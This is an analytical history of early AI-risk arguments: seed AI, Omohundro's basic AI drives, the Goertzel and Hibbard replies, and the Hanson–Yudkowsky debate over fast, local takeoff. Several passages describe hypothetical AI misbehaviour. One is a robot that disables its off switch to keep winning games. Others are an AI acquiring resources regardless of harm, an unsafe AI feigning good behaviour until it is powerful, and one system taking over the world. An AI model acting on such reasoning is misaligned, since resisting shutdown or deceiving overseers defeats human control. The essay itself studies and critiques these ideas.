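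The chapter also contains his best explanation of why there might be one AI instead of many. AIs could share thoughts, memories and skills directly, in the form their minds store them, while people have to put theirs into words. Several AIs might therefore in effect merge into one, a property he called "agglomerativity", and the line between a group and an individual might be peculiar to humans. People cooperate because no one can have a bigger brain than the species allows. Six humans have a fair advantage over one human, he wrote, but one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees. A project with a lot of hardware might therefore never divide it among several AIs.

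That could well be true within a project, but AIs from different projects that pursue different goals have a reason not to merge, just as rival companies do not share their secrets merely because they could do so by email. Agglomerativity might therefore explain why one laboratory would have a single system, without settling whether there would be only one in the world.

### One ingredient of three

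In February 2002, a member of another mailing list suggested that Friendliness and "Seediness" were separate applications that programmers would build on top of a general AI. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, replied that "Seed AI = General AI + self-improving AI + Friendly AI." He guessed that 80% of the effort would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI self-improving and 10% into making it Friendly.

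The percentages are Yudkowsky's guess about work, and he offered no calculation. The formula matters because general AI is only one term in it, so someone in his circle who spoke of general AI in 2002 had not yet said that it would rewrite itself, or what it would want. The formula leaves out world power because he expected that to follow from the rest. Including Friendliness is odd, because a self-improving AI that harmed people would then not count as a seed AI, although it would fit both the 1999 definition and the one in *Levels of Organization*. He evidently included it because he was listing what he meant to build.

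The split does suggest how people could later conflate the terms. If self-improvement takes an eighth as much work as general intelligence, whoever manages the larger task could soon manage the smaller. It might even take no extra work, because a general AI that can program as well as its makers can presumably work on its own code, whether or not anyone designed it to. Yudkowsky defined general intelligence and self-improvement separately, but he predicted that they would arrive very close together.

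## How the risk writers took up the name "AGI" and gave it goals, 2002–2010

Yudkowsky had seen the name "Artificial General Intelligence" by 2002, in the subtitle of the book for which he wrote his paper on seed AI, but he was slow to use it. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) still wrote "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", though he told readers that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. He used "optimisation process" to mean anything that steers the world towards a small set of outcomes among a vast number of possible ones. That name describes the machine's effect on the world but not how many kinds of task it can handle.

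"AGI" entered Yudkowsky's writing on risk with *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which he wrote for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom co-edited. He circulated a draft in 2006 and thanked Goertzel, among others, for comments. He mostly writes "AI", and sometimes "true AI" or "strong AI". He uses "Artificial General Intelligence" in only a few sentences, where he attributes fairly modest properties to it.

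In one of them, Yudkowsky equates "a true AI" with "an Artificial General Intelligence" and expects it to be able to change its beliefs about facts. In the next, he imagines an AGI built before Copernicus, which could have discovered that its programmers were wrong to think the Sun orbits the Earth. A little later he mentions an "AGI programmer" who knows decision theory and so would not be tempted to build in communism, or any other fixed political programme, as if it were a goal. These sentences describe a machine that can learn more than its makers knew and pursue the ends they give it, but they do not mention self-improvement or power.

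In the remaining sentence, from his discussion of sudden jumps in intelligence, Yudkowsky writes that we must solve the problem of Friendly AI "before Artificial General Intelligence is created, not afterward". This deadline makes sense only if AGI becomes dangerous almost as soon as it exists. A machine that could only do an accountant's job would leave people some time to work on its goals. Yudkowsky used the term here as though it implied the rest of his argument, although he did not redefine it.

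### Minds in general and the power of intelligence

Yudkowsky begins his argument by warning against imagining AIs as people. He asks readers to picture a map of all possible minds. All humans fit into one tiny circle, inside a slightly larger circle for all biological life, and the rest of the map is for other possible minds. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia, so asking what we would do in the machine's place is a bad way to predict its behavior. He compares this mistake to that of pulp magazine cover artists who drew insect-like aliens carrying off women in torn dresses, without wondering why a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

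This is a good reason to distrust intuition, but it does not show which minds are likely. Engineers keep the designs that seem to do what they want, rather than picking designs at random. It is still an open question how far the actual behavior of those designs can differ from what the engineers want.

Yudkowsky then argues that people underestimate intelligence because the word makes them think of Einstein, when they should think of humans as opposed to lizards. On a scale from amoeba to human, he writes, everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot. He defines human general intelligence as the capacity to handle a wide range of mental tasks that other species cannot comprehend, which is close to the modest definition of AGI. People started out without significant claws or armour and went on to invent guns, which counts against the idea that intelligence is no match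 for a gun.

If this is right, general ability leads to power even without self-improvement. But the comparison is between species. A single early human had general intelligence and was still in danger from lions. Humans made guns only after thousands of generations had accumulated knowledge, and an AGI would arrive in a world full of people, who are also generally intelligent and already have guns. So the comparison suggests that an AI would be powerful if it were as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, but it provides little evidence about an AI that is roughly our equal.

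Yudkowsky also warned against the common mistake of inferring what an AI will do from what it could do, which he called the "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake". In his example, someone argues that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities. The argument doesn't establish that the superintelligence would want to bake them. He raised the same objection to both hopeful and alarming arguments, including the argument that an AI would wipe out humanity because it could. He also applied it to self-improvement, since a machine able to improve itself need not choose to.

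### A chain reaction and a first mover

Yudkowsky's main illustration of how suddenly an AI might improve was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies out. Fermi calculated that this average would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last control rod in stages. Each time the radiation rose and then levelled off, until the final stage, when it kept rising even though nobody had suddenly added a lot more material. In the same way, Yudkowsky wrote, there is a huge difference between an AI in which one improvement triggers 0.9994 others on average and one in which it triggers 1.0006.

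Yudkowsky had used the same threshold in his 1998 reply to More. Growth just above it takes many rounds. At 1.0006, each round's gain is only 0.06% larger than the last, so the gain doubles after about 1,155 rounds. Most neutrons complete a round in a small fraction of a second, but if a round of AI improvement takes a week of experiments, the doubling takes 22 years. Improvement above the threshold can therefore continue but, if the rounds are long, be too slow for anyone to call it an explosion. Yudkowsky answered that transistors are much faster than neurons. That shortens the thinking, but it does less to shorten an experiment that has to run for a week on the same transistors.

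He gave other reasons to expect a jump that do not depend on self-improvement. Human brains grew gradually, under steady evolutionary pressure, but our ancestors went "from caves to skyscrapers" in what was, for evolution, an instant. He also suggested that a promising demonstration might attract $100 million, enough for its makers to buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI close to a thousand times as intelligent, but thought the effect would have to be calculated before anyone could rely on that doubt.

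He relied on speed, as he had in 2001, to explain how an intelligent machine would become powerful. A mind a million times faster than ours would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. He imagined one that worked out how proteins fold and had the beginnings of nanotechnology about a week later. He acknowledged that he had made up this route and argued that a faster mind would probably find a better one. After that, the AI could rearrange the solar system unopposed, and people would be in danger simply because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

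Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one laboratory refuses to cooperate. A majoritarian strategy needs most developers to cooperate, and a local strategy needs only one project with enough talent and money. If one bad AI can do only limited damage, as one criminal can in a mostly law-abiding society, it is enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Laws could help, for instance by requiring researchers to report how they had tried to make their AIs Friendly.

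A majority is no use, however, if the first AI to cross the threshold determines the outcome for everyone. Yudkowsky called this a "first-mover effect", and gave humans and chimpanzees as an example, since our ancestors were only slightly ahead and ended up with all the technology. If AI has a first mover, one project has to make it Friendly on the first try. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, but preferred to plan for them either way, because a plan designed for slow AI would fail catastrophically if there were a first mover, whereas a project prepared for a first mover could switch to helping the majority.

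In 2001 he had treated the single AI as the easier case for a designer, but by now he was stressing how hard it would be. In both texts he predicts a single machine because he expects a sharp jump and a lead that nobody else can close. A reader could accept everything he says about AGI's ability to learn and still reject both of those expectations.

### Omohundro's drives

Yudkowsky had insisted that claims about an AI's motives need their own argument. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro offered one in March 2008 at AGI-08, the first conference on AGI, held in Memphis. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), he described his audience as about 130 scientists interested in building general-purpose AIs. He told them that "almost every" sufficiently powerful AI, including their own systems, would come to behave in certain ways unless people designed it very carefully.

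Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, calls these ways of behaving "drives" and defines them as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He therefore thought that designers could do something about them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explains them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

1. It will try to improve itself. A better algorithm helps it in every game it will ever play, so the change is worth a lot of trouble. A botched change would hurt it in every future game too, which gives it a reason to study its own workings first.
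2. It will try to make its goals clear and consistent. If it also plays checkers, it has to decide how much a game of each is worth. Omohundro expected it to end up with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how desirable it is.
3. It will protect that utility function. If someone altered the robot to prefer checkers, it would play less chess, which is a bad outcome by the standard it has now.
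4. It will protect its measure of success from corruption. A robot whose goal is to raise the number on its win counter can simply change the number. A robot whose goal is to win actual games gains nothing by that.
5. It will protect itself, because a robot that no longer runs plays no chess.
6. It will acquire resources and use them efficiently. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that it would benefit from money for chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal makes it care whom it hurts to get them.

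Omohundro allowed for three cases in which a machine might not protect its utility function. In the first, the function refers to itself, as when the machine wants its stored function to be zero for as long as possible. In the second, the function is so large that deleting an unused part would save valuable storage. The third case came from Carl Shulman, who later worked with the Singularity Institute. A machine might give itself a taste for revenge and let others see it, so that they would be less likely to attack.

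An example with invented numbers shows how self-protection works. Suppose the robot values every win equally, now or later, and expects to win 5 games a day for the next 1,000 days. It thinks there is an even chance that its owners will shut it down for good tonight. If it does nothing, it can expect half of 5,000 wins, or 2,500. If it spends the afternoon disabling the switch, it will miss 3 wins but can then expect 4,997. So it disables the switch, although nobody gave it a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily follows this logic. Omohundro had expected adults to start discussing safer designs, but some stood up at his lectures, red in the face, and screamed.

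### Does generality supply the drives?

The logic is simple, but small changes to the robot alter the result. If its goal covers only the game in progress, it has no reason to touch the switch once that game is over. If its program can choose only among legal chess moves, it cannot consider the switch. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, also makes this last objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the possibilities its designers defined, so more computing power would never lead it to look for a way round the off switch.

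That is correct for a narrow program like Deep Blue, but the objection is weaker for an AGI. A machine that can reason about a wide range of subjects can presumably reason about electricity, its owners and its own off switch, so it could notice that it can resist being switched off. It would still need a reason to resist, and in Omohundro's example the reason is that it cares about thousands of future games.

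Omohundro told the conference that he defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. He argued from economic theory that such a system would come to act as if it had a utility function, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles and never be better off. By the underlying theorem, an agent that avoids exploitation must act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

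But the theorem does not determine what the utility function values. A machine could have consistent preferences and rank outcomes by how well it has followed its owner's latest instruction, including an instruction to shut down. Letting the owner switch it off would then waste nothing it values. An article in Scientific American describes a later proposal for a machine that is unsure what its objective should be. Such a machine has a reason to accept shutdown, since the person at the switch may know better. So a machine with a utility function need not resist shutdown. The worrying behaviour depends on what the function values, over what period, and how certain the machine is of its objective.

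The argument also assumes that the machine can modify itself. Omohundro considered denying machines access to their own code, or even building in a revulsion against changing it. He thought neither safeguard would hold, because a truly intelligent machine would treat such barriers as problems to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do the thinking it could not do itself. This is plausible for a very capable machine that already has a lasting goal. General ability alone guarantees much less, since most accountants have general intelligence but could not break into their bank's computers.

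The argument's history also suggests that self-modification was an extra ingredient. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, a companion paper for a 2007 meeting in San Francisco, Omohundro (2007) took self-improving systems as his subject and called them a promising new approach to building AI. Six months later, in Memphis, he argued that AGI researchers' systems would improve themselves whatever their design.

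The Singularity Institute soon relied on Omohundro's work. In their 2010 summary of its case, Yudkowsky and colleagues cite him for the claim that many AIs "will converge toward a tendency to maximize some goal", which is more careful than Omohundro's own "almost every". They conclude that a broad range of AI designs could look safe at first and then, after an intelligence explosion, cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing their goals. The summary uses "AI" throughout, so even in 2010 the Institute did not need the name "AGI" to make its whole case.

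### Hibbard's reply

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, objected to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Their builders would then wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would want people to be happy. The chapter used this proposal as an example of technical failure, where a program works in training and does something else later. Yudkowsky retold a story, which he admitted might be apocryphal, about a neural network that the US Army had trained to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had all been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds. He argued that a superintelligence with Hibbard's goal might likewise count tiny molecular smiley faces as happy people and fill the galaxy with them.

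In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, which Hibbard had proposed, with one kind of neural network. Reinforcement learning is a general framework in which a machine learns whatever behaviour earns it reward. Hibbard also argued that Yudkowsky's example contradicted itself, because its AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

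The charge of contradiction fails if the builders fix the AI's goal early and the rest of the AI keeps learning. The AI could then know that a smiley face is not a person and still pursue it because smiley faces satisfy its goal, just as people enjoy the taste of a sweetener they know contains no sugar. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his chapter that programmers do not hand their code to the AI for it to correct, because "the code is the AI". Hibbard's charge is stronger if the AI's understanding of happiness improves with the rest of it. By 2004 he had revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would keep training the machine to recognise happiness.

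Hibbard and Yudkowsky agreed that the machine would have goals. Hibbard described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and pointed out that Legg and Hutter used it too. Researchers in the programme therefore already commonly thought of AI as having goals. Yudkowsky added the idea that a wrong goal might stay fixed while the machine's power grew without limit.

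### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

The most prominent reply came from Goertzel, who had put "AGI" on the cover of a book. In 2008 the Singularity Institute and his company, Novamente, had jointly provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and for a time he held the title of the Institute's Director of Research. When he blogged about his work in 2010, people influenced by the Institute left many comments hoping it would fail, so that he would not kill everybody. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust".

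Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered them. The Scary Idea is that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI might wipe out humanity, and disputed only that this was likely. Although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky wrote on the subject, he had not found the argument set out clearly anywhere, so he reconstructed it from four premises:

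1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design to begin with, a hard takeoff will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

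Goertzel found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible. He doubted that human values are fragile, since they have kept changing throughout history and take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong view on what a takeoff would lead to and wanted experiments.

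In the online discussion that followed, one reader objected that Goertzel had misdescribed the worry about values. The reader said the main worry was that programmers would fail to give the machine roughly human values in the first place, rather than that those values would later drift. This is closer to what Yudkowsky had argued with his smiley-face example, and pointing to the long history of changing human values does not answer it. Another reader argued, along Omohundro's lines, that an AI with vague and shifting goals would eventually build a successor with precise goals that would never change. That might happen, but the argument assumes that the vague goals would favour such a successor.

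Goertzel was right that showing something to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely, but a risk can be substantial without being likely. Someone who gave even odds to a hard takeoff, and even odds to such a takeoff ending badly, would put the danger at 25%, which is too low to support the Scary Idea but still far higher than most people would be comfortable with.

His own plan was to build early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers and robot butlers, and study how they behave. Humanity could use the theory that came out of this work to decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He doubted provably safe AGI was feasible, partly because he suspected any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be unpredictable to some degree. He worried more about "nasty humans" misusing early AGIs than about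 a takeoff.

The Institute's 2010 summary warns that an unsafe AI might imitate a well-behaved one until it was powerful, because its makers would otherwise destroy it. This is a problem for the experiments, because a toddler too simple to think of pretending would be safe to study, but its good behaviour would be weak evidence about a successor that could pretend. Goertzel's point about unpredictability also weakens his case for experiments, since it applies to predictions from experiments as well as to proofs. Still, early experiments would at least show whether the toddlers improve themselves and how fast, which nobody had evidence about in 2010.

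Much of the quarrel was over what "an AGI" would be. Goertzel used the term for an artificial toddler, which might need years of further research to develop further. His critics took it to mean a machine that could start rewriting itself at any moment, as Yudkowsky had thought a seed AI might do long before it equalled a human being. Their view depended on an assumption about how early self-improvement takes off, which was easy to overlook because both sides used the same word.

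By January 2012 the Institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, was using Goertzel's term "AGI" for the Institute's own subject. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he said the Institute studied "AGI safety". He began with points on which he and Goertzel agreed, including that technology could prevent involuntary death and that humanity was on a risky course in any case.

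### Seed AI as a kind of AGI

The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, defined seed AI as one kind of AGI. The entry's revision history is undated. An early version defines seed AI as an AGI from which a recursively self-improving AGI would develop, and a later version defines it as an AGI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code without human intervention. The entry contrasts seed AI with "most current approaches to AGI", which aim directly at a mind of human ability, and gives IBM's quiz-playing program Watson as an example of those approaches.

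The entry calls a seed AI an AGI, but expects it to start with minimal intelligence and reach human level only after many rounds of rewriting itself. A program with minimal intelligence cannot handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so it is not yet an AGI in the sense Legg and Hutter or Goertzel would have recognised. The wiki's editors called it an AGI because of what they expected it to become.

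The entry also describes a seed AI as able to understand its utility function and so preserve it, which makes Omohundro's third drive part of the description. One version concluded from this that if the first seed AI had a friendly goal and could predict the effects of its changes well enough, it would remain safe indefinitely. The editors listed the Singularity Institute and OpenCog among the organisations trying to build a seed AI. Someone later marked the page as needing an update because it still described the Institute that way.

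## The dispute over whether one system could outrun the world, 2008–2013

A seed AI can take over the world only if it keeps most of its improvements to itself. If a dozen rival AIs got each new improvement within a week, they would all advance together, and people would face an economy of very capable machines, none of them in charge. Yudkowsky expected the first AI past the threshold to leave the others behind, but others may cross it soon afterwards or copy the first one's methods.

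The economist Robin Hanson, who had pressed Yudkowsky for clarification in 1998, debated this problem with him in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and again in person in 2011. MIRI collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky claimed that AI would probably undergo "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in a later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). By "fast" he meant over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, and by "local" he meant within one AI. That AI would become far smarter than anything else around and could soon produce technology that people would need decades to develop, probably including advanced nanotechnology. He called this "FOOM", meant as a sound effect.

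Hanson also thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, and he expected the world economy to double every one to twelve months once it did. But he objected to the word "local". This objection bears on the meaning of "AGI" because neither general ability nor self-improvement determines who ends up with the gains.

### UberTool and the inventor of the mouse

Hanson opened with the business plan of an imaginary company, UberTool. It would spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another, keep the main improvements secret, and carry on until its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. Tools had helped people improve other tools before, sometimes in a circle, so that a whole set improved together. Hanson counted no more than three such episodes in human history that had changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool wanted to start another by itself,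 and he asked what would convince an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, apparently without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better if he had traveled to the future and seen modern software. He wrote that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

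Yudkowsky attributed the difference to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure. A mouse may help an engineer edit a program faster, but it doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own reasoning also gets better at making the next improvement. Engelbart's failure is therefore weak evidence about seed AI. But this doesn't answer Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights, because an AI might need those too, and other people's AIs might have most of them.

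Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a race to innovate gets ahead. Leads are larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when one win makes the next more likely. They are smaller when competitors need inputs from each other, share standards, or can see what the others are doing. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while early farmers and industrialists left far more room for rivals, mainly, he thought, because more information leaked to them. Yudkowsky agreed with all these factors. He added that leads would be larger between competitors with very different designs, and that AI projects with different values would share less than Engelbart did with fellow scientists. The two largely agreed about which factors mattered, but disagreed about how much information would leak from AI research and how much would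 depend on a few choices.

### Intelligence as many parts

Hanson expected many small choices because of how he thought minds work. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a very compressed version of the argument from Hanson's later book. Hanson compares brains to ecosystems, cities and economies, where overall design matters less than "a mass of capable detail". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Hanson thinks this is because many distinct modules contribute to each task, rather than because of a single central faculty that one clever idea could improve. If a hundred modules contributed equally to some ability, doubling the output of one would raise the total by only 1%. A lone AI would have to improve the modules one after another, while an economy could put specialists on all of them at once and let them trade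 the results.

He put even more weight on content, meaning everything that people have learned and built. In the 2011 debate he imagined giving some humans better-designed brains and leaving them in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He said the rest of us would still outcompete them, because we have a vast base of accumulated knowledge and they would have to start again.

In the book, Hanson compares the local explosion to a comic-book plot in which a super-villain's secret AI invents super-weapons and takes over the world. A resemblance to fiction isn't evidence either way, but he follows it with fifteen arguments, most of them only a clause long. He argues, for example, that high-level design has mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser, who considers Hanson one of the best-informed critics of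 the idea, agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites support his case less strongly than his wording suggests.

### Recursion, insight and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main reason for thinking that one system could outrun the world was recursion. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the idea with two bond investors. One spends the interest and receives the same amount every year, so the total received grows linearly, as $y = mt$. The other buys more bonds with the interest, so $dy/dt = my$ and the holding grows exponentially, as $y = e^{mt}$. An AI that kept improving its own mind would be like the second investor, and Yudkowsky thought this loop would either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", his term for a very rapid rise in capability. Growth at a pace that people could follow would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thought unlikely.

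One reader objected that $m$ can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. Growth of 3% per period doubles the total in about 23 periods, which could be years or days. Yudkowsky had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the range of human timescales is narrow, so an AI's speed would probably fall outside it, just as most of the universe is far too hot or too cold to live in. This argument assumes that an AI's speed has nothing to do with people. Another reader pointed out that people do all the early work on an AI, and that it relies on the human economy for parts for some time afterward, so at least the start of its growth is tied to human speeds. Recursion doesn't make growth local either, since a whole economy can also reinvest its gains.

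His second answer was insight. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he defined an insight as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Researchers with an insight into intelligence might suddenly pull ahead of those without it, and an AI's growth would jump again once it could do AI theory itself. During the debate he guessed that about ten such insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, separated existing programs from a superhuman one. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones. If Yudkowsky was right about the number, progress could be sudden, but it might not stay local for long, because a few short ideas leak much more easily than thousands of small adjustments.

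Yudkowsky also pointed to chimpanzees, which share about 95% of our genetic material but have never built a city. In his account, one change in our ancestors' minds led to another, perhaps from modelling other people to language to politics, until "we fell up the stairs". Hanson replied that human and chimpanzee brains differ only modestly, and that humans got ahead mainly by sharing culture, which may grow rapidly once a species is just good enough at sharing it. If so, our ancestors are a poor model for an AI that keeps its discoveries secret, because they succeeded by sharing theirs.

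Finally, Yudkowsky argued that AIs would find it hard to share what they had learned. The designs he saw at AGI conferences were so diverse that he could hardly imagine any two of them doing so. Even two AIs of the same design might each form their own concept of an apple on first seeing one, and the thoughts they built on that concept would be "effectively written in a different language". He thought improvements to source code would be just as hard to share. Hanson replied that nearly every technology starts out in many styles and then settles on one, as cars did after some early makers tried steam. He argued that sharing would become easier once AI designs converged.

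### The chain reaction in numbers

Yudkowsky again used Fermi's reactor to illustrate how improvement might run away. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he suggested standing a long way back from a self-improving AI, blurring your eyes, and asking how many further improvements each improvement triggers on average. Call this number $k$ and suppose that all the improvements are the same size. The first one triggers $k$ more, those trigger $k^2$ between them, and so on, which gives a total of

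$$S = 1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the 1 is just $k$ times the whole series, so $S = 1 + kS$. If $k$ is below 1, it follows that

$$S = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

At $k = 0.5$ the total is 2, so the original improvement leads to only one more. At $k = 0.9$ the total is 10, and when $k$ is 1 or more it has no limit.

The model leaves out how long each round takes, which made a large difference in the reactor. The reactor's $k$ was 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further decay of fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, $k$ would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away. The delay meant that output doubled only every two minutes, so Fermi had plenty of time to shut the reactor down. Yudkowsky notes that with the same $k$ from prompt neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

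The model also keeps $k$ fixed, although later improvements may be harder to find. Suppose $k$ starts at 1.2, well above the threshold, and falls by 0.1 after each round. The gains grow for two rounds, hold steady for one and then shrink, totaling about 8.4 times the first improvement. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2013 post, argues that software can only get so efficient, since a program that is 25% efficient can double its efficiency only twice. This is true of a program with a fixed task, but nobody knows how far existing methods of thinking are from the best possible ones. Yudkowsky himself warned that an AI would not grow as smoothly as a pile of uranium, because it cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

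The most important omission for the dispute with Hanson is where the further improvements happen. Suppose each improvement triggers 0.2 more in the AI that made it and 0.9 more in all the other AIs together. For the whole population $k$ is 1.1, so the population takes off. An AI working alone in secret would have a $k$ of only 0.2, and its total gains would level off at 1.25 times its first improvement. Yudkowsky's scenario requires $k$ to be above 1 inside a single system. Evidence that AI progress feeds on itself could fit either that scenario or one where $k$ is above 1 only for the population as a whole.

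### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky tried to make the question more precise in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the 2013 paper in which he treated the size of Good's returns as an open problem. A mind can invest its thinking in getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which then do more thinking for it to invest. He calls the yield the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and sketches three possibilities:

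- In an "intelligence fizzle", $k$ is below 1. Each equal step in ability costs exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- In an "intelligence combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1. AIs join the world economy and gradually speed up its growth, but none of them accounts for more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
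- In an "intelligence explosion", $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short. The AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other computers, so it does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

His main evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. If each step in intelligence were much harder than the last, the later steps should have taken our ancestors far longer. But the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

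He also makes an argument from energy use. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking had little value, natural selection would have favored the lower energy use and brains would have shrunk. Instead they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better brain designs must have made larger brains worthwhile. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light.

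This is good evidence against sharply diminishing returns, at least up to human level. Yudkowsky concedes that it is weaker evidence of how large the returns are, and he finds it hard to separate the effect of better brains from humans' other advantages. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees, and only humans can talk and write. If we attribute more of our success to writing, we have to attribute less to brain design. If passing on knowledge was a threshold that our species crossed once, an AI could not expect to gain as much by crossing it again. Yudkowsky replies that we may be only 1% of the way past it, since AIs could copy themselves and hand over whole skills. That reply is in some tension with his claim that even AIs of the same design would struggle to share their thoughts, although exact copies would presumably find it easier than AIs that had learned separately.

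In chess, a fixed program gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles, which looks like the fizzle. But the programs themselves have also improved. Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations a second, while the later Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion. If the ratings are comparable, Deep Rybka 3 should take about 95% of the points in a match between them, with a fifth of the computing power.

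But people improved the chess programs, rather than the programs improving themselves, and progress sped up once people began to publish the code. Yudkowsky admits that this evidence and Hanson's argument about converging designs had moved him significantly towards thinking that a shared takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". The chess example therefore supports his view that better software can do a great deal, but counts somewhat against his view that the gains would stay in one place.

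### When a small lead becomes a large one

Section 3.9 of the paper is about whether an explosion would be local or spread out. Yudkowsky first asks why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead of the rest, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Early humans did pull steadily away from chimpanzees, who could not import human genes. The answer for AIs therefore depends on whether they would be more like countries or more like species.

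He describes two extremes. In the local one, a few secretive projects use designs too different to share, and one finds a basic improvement that nobody else has. In the global one, many similar AIs trade their discoveries, and an AI earns more by selling an innovation than by keeping it. Laggards catch up quickly, and no part of the economy could take off alone. He leans towards the local extreme, mostly because he expects returns so large that the other factors hardly matter. If some trick led to superintelligence within five seconds, he writes, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find it in the same five seconds.

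Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, with one three months behind. If ability on some scale doubles every year, the leader is always about 19% ahead. If it doubles every week, three months is thirteen doublings, and the leader is about 8,000 times ahead. But if leaks cut the delay to one day, the lead falls to about 10% even with weekly doubling. So very fast growth can make a small head start decisive if the leader can keep its methods secret for longer than a doubling takes. Anyone who expects AI to improve over years therefore has much less reason to expect a single dominant machine.

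The global case would not necessarily be safer for people. Improvements that spread easily among AIs would not transfer to human brains, and Yudkowsky thought people would tend to fall behind unless some of the AIs specifically wanted to help them. Humans could therefore lose control even if Hanson was right that no single system would take it.

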